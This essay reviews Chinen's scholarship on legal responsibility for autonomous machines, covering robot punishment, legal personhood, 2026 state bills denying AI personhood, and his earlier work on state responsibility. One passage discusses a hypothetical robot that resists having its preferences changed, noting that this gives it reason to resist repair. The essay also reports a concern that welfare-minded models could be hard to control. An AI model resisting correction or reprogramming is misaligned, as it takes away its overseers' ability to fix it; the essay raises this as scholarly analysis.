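The most direct way to place responsibility in a machine is to program it to obey the law. A car can have speed limits in its software, for example. Chinen thinks this approach has limits, because law can't always be reduced to rules a machine can apply in advance. Courts often decide only afterward whether an act was reasonable or proportionate. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, who studied military robots, add that machines will face situations their designers never anticipated.

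Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommend combining top-down principles with bottom-up learning. Designers would give the machine general principles, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. These apply widely but are vague, so the machine would also learn from particular situations. Wallach and Allen compare the result to virtue, which Aristotle said people acquire through practice.

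Such a machine still needs to learn from the right examples, and people may not want it to act as they would. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Chinen cites a study in which 90% of respondents said a human should divert it. When Peter Danielson asked about a train driven by a robot, only 37% said the robot should. The figures come from different surveys, and Chinen mentions problems with Danielson's method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

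J. Storrs Hall instead asks whether the threat of punishment could influence a machine. He imagines a robot that wants only money and can pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the $10. If someone threatens it with a $6 fine for doing so, the $10 bill is worth only $4 to it, and it takes the $5.

The example works because the robot is certain to pay the fine. If it pays with probability *p*, the $10 bill is worth 10 − 6*p* dollars on average, which is less than $5 only when *p* is above five-sixths. A robot with a one-in-four chance of escaping the fine would take the $10. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that a fine would deter an AI system only if its programming sought economic gain without regard for the criminal law. Designers who can choose a robot's goals would do better not to build a system with that goal.

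Hall also supposes that the robot can choose whether to have its preferences changed so that it would rather have $5. It prefers to stay as it is, because by its present standards the change would cost it money. Chinen infers that the threat of reprogramming could also influence a robot. It could, but it would also give the robot a reason to resist repair.

Asaro replies to Hall that, besides deterring the offender, punishment serves retribution, deters other people and reforms wrongdoers. Other writers suggest punishing a program by confining it to one part of a network or deleting it without a backup. Sparrow doubts that these measures would satisfy people, since he thinks punishment requires suffering. Designers could try to build machines that suffer, but Chinen asks whether it would be ethical to build something that can feel anything like pain.

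### A legal person without money

Legislatures could avoid these problems by making machines legal persons without deciding whether the machines have minds. Supporters of this idea point out that ships and corporations already have legal status. Samir Chopra and Laurence White would hold some machines themselves liable, partly because they expect victims to have trouble with products liability claims. The law could require each machine to hold a minimum amount of capital, and Lawrence Solum suggests that a program acting as a trustee could insure against its own mistakes.

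Ships are a poor precedent. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that lawsuits "against" a ship let a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown, but don't give the ship legal standing. Corporations are a better precedent, but unlike machines, they are organizations of people.

Chinen acknowledges the main difficulty in a footnote. Unless machines can earn and keep their own income, any money they pay will come from some person or company, which brings back responsibility by association. He adds that where a corporation pays, its shareholders arguably should bear the cost because they profit from the machine. This is the shared-benefits argument, which he earlier found incomplete.

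Personhood could also reduce what victims receive. Suppose a taxi company turned each of its cars into a legal person with $100,000 of capital, and one of them caused $1 million of damage. Unless a court could hold the company liable, the victim would go uncompensated for $900,000. Chesterman warns that companies would have an incentive to move their risks onto such "persons". If a central fund paid instead, he says, the arrangement would be closer to compulsory insurance, and the machine's personality would be a "mere formality".

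Chinen then asks whether machines with legal duties should also have rights. If legislatures create these rights, they may be able to take them away. If rights depend on some quality that machines could share with humans, someone has to identify that quality. Sparrow would give a machine full moral status only when it was hard to choose between its existence and a human life. David Gunkel asks whether machines might be moral patients, beings owed moral concern whether or not anyone can blame them for what they do.

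The practical case for giving machines legal duties offers little support for giving them the kind of rights humans have. Alexander and colleagues distinguish corporate personhood, which lawmakers create for their own purposes, from human personhood, which lawmakers recognize because of what humans already are. They argue that nobody can "upgrade" the corporate kind into the human kind. They think that recognizing certain very humanlike machines as persons in the human sense might one day keep the law coherent, but they would still treat today's systems as objects. Chinen's forecast could still be right about psychology, since people who get used to suing robots may also start to blame them.

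### What makes designers careful

The forecast rests on the claim that people's dislike of sharing blame will drive the design of well-behaved machines. Chinen mentions several other reasons developers have to build such machines, none of which depends on discomfort about blame. Customers prefer safe products. Wallach expects robots that can handle ethical questions to open new markets, and he expects calls for regulation if robots fail to respect human laws and values. In 2014 the U.S. Office of Naval Research offered $7.5 million for research on robots capable of moral reasoning.

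The claim also conflicts with Chinen's warning that designers and manufacturers who escape legal responsibility will lose a reason to avoid making dangerous machines. If that warning is right, reluctance to hold them responsible should make machines *less* safe. He could answer that the reluctance works through public opinion, because people who can't find anyone to blame for accidents will demand fewer accidents. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. A useful test would compare the safety of machines built under strict liability with that of similar machines whose makers rarely have to pay damages.

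### The forecast and later events

In February 2017, within months of the article's official date, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", as Chesterman recounts. This fits Chinen's prediction that practical concerns about compensation would lead to calls for personhood. But in a resolution on AI liability in October 2020, the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

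American states have gone further in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, consciousness or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, dates Tennessee's law to April 2026. Its sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

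Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The state's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his AI proposals.

Liability is one of the main motives for bills that deny AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A Kentucky proposal would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Chinen expected the problem of who answers for harm to strengthen the case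 for personhood, but these legislators drew the opposite conclusion from it. Their bills are some evidence that calls for machine personhood have become prominent enough to worry people. The evidence is weak, though, because several bills copied a list from Utah's law that also excludes things like weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review.

Scholars have continued to argue for legal personhood for machines. Rivers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars* (2026), argues that autonomous weapons work as "quasi-employees" of a military enterprise and so should have a legal duty not to attack civilians. The thesis also defends legal rights for some humanoid robots, even though it assumes that they cannot feel anything. Neither argument depends on the machines having behaved well, which was expected to be the main reason people would call for personhood.

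Chinen's expectation about design has held up better. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law, even when users tell them to. Current systems can read ordinary legal texts, so engineers no longer have to translate each statute into code, which removes part of the difficulty Chinen described. *Law-Following AI* also proposes imposing legal duties directly on the agents. But it focuses mainly on the harm that lawless agents could do, and says much less about whether it is fair to blame the people behind the agents.

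A dispute in late 2026 was about moral concern for machines rather than blame. Anthropic announced in October that it would ban sustained and needless cruelty toward its models in extreme cases. According to The Regulatory Review, the company calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, says AI systems are not conscious. TechSpot reported in December that he considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Chinen expected good behavior to lead people to take machines seriously as moral beings, but Suleyman fears that taking them seriously will make them behave worse. But Anthropic's ban doesn't require anyone to treat a model as a person. Alexander and colleagues note that the law protects animals from cruelty even though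 it classifies them as objects.

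## Chinen's earlier and later work, and who has cited the article

Much of Chinen's case against associational responsibility comes from his earlier article, *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, published in the European Journal of International Law in 2014. In it, he asked why ordinary citizens should pay when their state breaks international law.

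### Making citizens pay for their state

A state that breaks international law owes full reparation for the harm. Its citizens bear the cost through higher taxes or reduced government spending on them. Chinen calls a state's duties to other states horizontal and its duties to its own citizens vertical. The vertical duties now include human rights such as health care and education, and he worries that a state may have to neglect these to pay what it owes abroad.

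His main example is Paraguay. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Paraguay had failed to provide water, food, health care and education to members of the Xákmok Kásek indigenous community, and held it responsible for 13 deaths. Two years later, an arbitral tribunal acting under a treaty with Switzerland ordered Paraguay to pay a private investor $39 million plus interest. Chinen doesn't claim that the award took money from the community's health care. Paraguay never argued that it couldn't afford both the award and its human rights obligations, and money saved on reparations wouldn't all have gone to human rights. But a poorer state facing a larger award could well have to choose between the two.

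The existing rules give citizens little protection. Their standard statement is the draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The Commission considered limiting reparations that would deprive a population of its means of subsistence, but rejected the idea because states might abuse it. Ian Brownlie, an arbitrator in an investment case against the Czech Republic, argued that damages should not cause "national economic disaster", but the tribunal still awarded the investor $267 million.

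Chinen looks for a justification for charging the citizens. They benefit from having a state, but most acquired their citizenship at birth and can't realistically emigrate, so they hardly chose the benefits. The political theorist Anna Stilz argues that citizens of a democracy can be responsible for its actions because it takes their rights into account. Chinen replies that voters in a modern democracy have too little control for this to count as consent. A rule based on consent would also have the odd result that democracies would have to pay while dictatorships might not.

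He finds none of these grounds fully satisfactory, and he uses complexity theory to explain why. The theory is about large systems whose overall behavior nobody planned. For example, birds that only try to keep up with the flock and avoid collisions can end up flying in a V. On this view, a state also emerges from countless interactions among its people, and its actions usually can't be traced directly to one citizen's conduct. He takes an example from David Bella, who describes how scientists following ordinary workplace rules and incentives could together produce biological weapons. Chinen infers that any rule passing a state's liability to its citizens will be arbitrary to some extent.

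That inference is doubtful, because causing a harm isn't the only good reason to help pay for it. Taxpayers routinely pay to repair flood damage that none of them caused, and few people call this arbitrary. Chinen also says it remains to be seen whether the theory describes real social groups or applies to them only by analogy.

### From states to machines

In the 2016 article the machine takes the place of the state, and the people who design, sell and use it take the place of the citizens. Chinen says that autonomous machines resemble groups because they too have "no souls or bodies" that would make them sensitive to condemnation or punishment. He reuses the four questions around which he organized the earlier discussion:

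- whether a group can be responsible at all
- which kinds of group can be
- when responsibility passes to the members
- what consequences should follow

Many of the authorities are the same too, although he does not cite the 2014 article.

Chinen's footnote dismissing Pasternak's distinction between punishment and compensation is almost word for word the same in both articles. He first wrote it about citizens, and the version in the machine article still discusses states. His dismissal is more plausible for citizens, because they can't buy insurance against their government's wars.

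Other parts of the argument also apply less well to supply chains than to states. Pasternak thinks citizens should accept equal shares of their state's costs because this is part of what citizenship means. Chinen repeats this in the 2016 article, but a carmaker and the company that supplies its cameras have no comparable tie. He also repeats the objection that states protect some vulnerable people without expecting anything in return, but it is hard to think of anyone in a supply chain in that position.

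The 2016 article leaves out consent, although consent fits companies that sign contracts better than it fits citizens. It also leaves out the human rights problem, which in 2014 was that people might lose health care because of something their government did. A manufacturer that pays damages usually loses only money, so the unfairness is less serious even if the reasoning is the same.

Both articles include Mark Reiff's worry that people who will be held liable for others' wrongs anyway have no reason to prevent them. In the 2014 version, Chinen says citizens in this position would have no incentive to use what little influence they have over their state. This seems backwards if they are liable only when the wrong occurs, because having to pay for a wrong gives them a reason to stop it. Engineers can also do far more to stop a machine from causing accidents than most citizens can do about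 foreign policy.

The earlier article has better support for one claim, that people dislike responsibility by association. There Chinen cites Bertram Malle, who studies how people assign blame and reports that they are fairly comfortable holding groups responsible but less comfortable holding individuals responsible as members of groups. This supports Chinen's forecast about machines where an engineer or an owner would have to pay, but counts against it where the defendant is a company like Tesla, because then people are blaming a group.

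Complexity theory is also missing from the 2016 article, though Chinen returned to it in a later book chapter. It would have let him explain cases where hundreds of engineers do ordinary work and the finished car does something none of them intended. But the explanation would have been too broad for his purposes. If a gap in responsibility opens whenever many people's work combines in unpredictable ways, it opens in any large organization, and the machine's autonomy matters much less.

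The biggest change is that people can do more about the problem when the wrongdoer is a machine. For states, Chinen could offer only "second-best" measures, such as having tribunals weigh the effect on citizens' human rights before awarding reparations, or having a state direct its reduced budget to those who need it most. Engineers can rebuild a machine, but nobody can rebuild a state so that it suffers a penalty and its citizens do not. A gap that Chinen thought might never close in international law could therefore push people to change the wrongdoer itself, which is how the problem of associational responsibility became an argument about co-evolution.

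### The 2019 book

In the first footnote of the 2016 article, Chinen announced a book based on it. *Law and Autonomous Machines* (Chinen 2019) keeps "co-evolution" in its subtitle and is 264 pages long, compared with the article's 56. Its table of contents follows the article closely. The matches below are based on the headings in the two works.

| 2016 article | 2019 book |
|---|---|
| Introduction and the issue | 1. The emerging challenge |
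| Existing legal doctrines | 2. Existing law and other forms of governance |
| The moral responsibility of the individual | 3. Individual responsibility |
| The literature of group responsibility | 4. The legal and moral responsibility of groups |
| A shift in emphasis to the victim or the harm | 5. Reframing responsibility |
| Widening the circle of responsible actors | 6. Altering the responsible agent |
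| Rote compliance with law | 7. Law-abiding machines and systems |
| The debate on moral agency, and machines susceptible to punishment | 8. Moral machines and systems |
| Legal status or personhood | 9. Machines and systems as legal and moral subjects |
| Conclusion | 10. Trigger events |

The book expands most visibly on machine design. In the article, programming machines to obey the law gets little more than a page, and personhood about four. Each has its own chapter in the book, as does the attempt to build moral machines. Individual and group responsibility also have separate chapters, so the groundwork from 2014 remains prominent. The later chapter titles refer to "machines and systems", which covers software with no body, such as a program that decides who gets a loan.

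"Other forms of governance" is a new heading, but Chinen had used the phrase in the article, in a sentence about how disputes over existing doctrine would be worked out, without saying what the other forms were. The title of the last chapter has no counterpart in the article, and Chinen doesn't explain there what would make society want to look inside complex systems for someone to blame. If the "trigger events" in that title are accidents or other shocks that set off legal change, the chapter would address this omission.

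The publisher's summary of Chinen's argument also differs slightly from the article. According to the summary, the pressure on responsibility strengthens incentives to build "even more advanced systems", and this strengthens calls to give machines legal and moral status. The word "status" can cover both rights and duties, so the summary avoids the article's switch between the two. It also leaves out the article's idea that machines would earn their standing through good behavior. These differences may not mean much, since the summary is only a few sentences of publisher's copy.

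### Tigers and baby steps

Chinen discussed the book in 2022 or early 2023 in AI and Faith's interview *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*. He described the reuse of old legal concepts as "bricolage", a term that Balkin took from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss.

The interviewer asked about one such concept, the liability of owners for harm their animals cause. Chinen answered that the first consideration is how autonomous the system is. If a corporation controls its AI system, the corporation is responsible, and that is fairly easy to establish. Once a system is too sophisticated for its owner to control, wild animals are the better comparison. Chinen said the law might then make the owner strictly liable "because of that relationship of ownership".

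This comparison is hard to reconcile with the 2016 article, in which a person's loss of control makes it harder to justify holding her responsible. A tiger's owner is liable because she chose to keep something she might not be able to control, even if she built the cage carefully. If that seems fair, responsibility by association may be easier to accept than Chinen had predicted. The comparison works less well for a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver, because such a car reduces danger, while keeping a tiger adds to it. It fits an experimental robot better.

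Chinen was somewhat more optimistic in the interview about programming cars to follow the law. He said that researchers were breaking driving down into separate scenarios, and that many traffic rules, such as those on speed, were already specific enough to help. Other rules are open to interpretation, which he would leave to courts rather than developers. But he admitted that even an engineer who designs a conventional car is interpreting the law to some extent.

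The interviewer also raised a report that Tesla's Autopilot would switch itself off when a collision was imminent. Chinen thought Tesla was right to hand control to the driver then, and called this the common approach. He then wondered whether it might be better to stop humans from intervening at all, since they are the source of error. If the car hands over control, the driver could still be blamed, even with no time to act, whereas if it never gives up control, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant.

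In an interview with AI and Faith, Chinen relied on ordinary fault to address biased AI, which doesn't require anyone to answer for a harm merely by association. He said a company that knows its hiring software learned from flawed data has a duty to check the results. He would start with the overall pattern of decisions, because systematic bias may be impossible to detect one applicant at a time. Ideally someone would also review each decision, but he conceded that this might not be workable.

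His view of the practical case for personhood had changed little. But he said a machine that can pay claims needs something like property, and perhaps some rights to go with it. He called these "baby steps in the direction of personhood". He also mentioned research on machine equivalents of emotion and pain, and expected it to encourage people to treat AI systems as people. This still seemed to him "very far in the future".

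By then Chinen was finishing *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, due out in 2023. In it, he traces how companies, states and international organizations together produce rules for AI, and argues that human rights should provide the overarching standards.

### Influence on other scholars

It is less clear how other scholars have used the 2016 article. A reference to Chinen on co-evolution could be to the article or the book, and someone who cites the book may not have read the article. AI and Faith's interviewer, for instance, took questions from the book. A scholar could also cite the article only for its survey of liability law, without taking a position on Chinen's forecast.

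Similar arguments in later work are poor evidence of Chinen's influence, because Matthias, Sparrow and Solum had already made many of the points he relies on. Later writers can also address the subject without responding to him, as Zerilli does.
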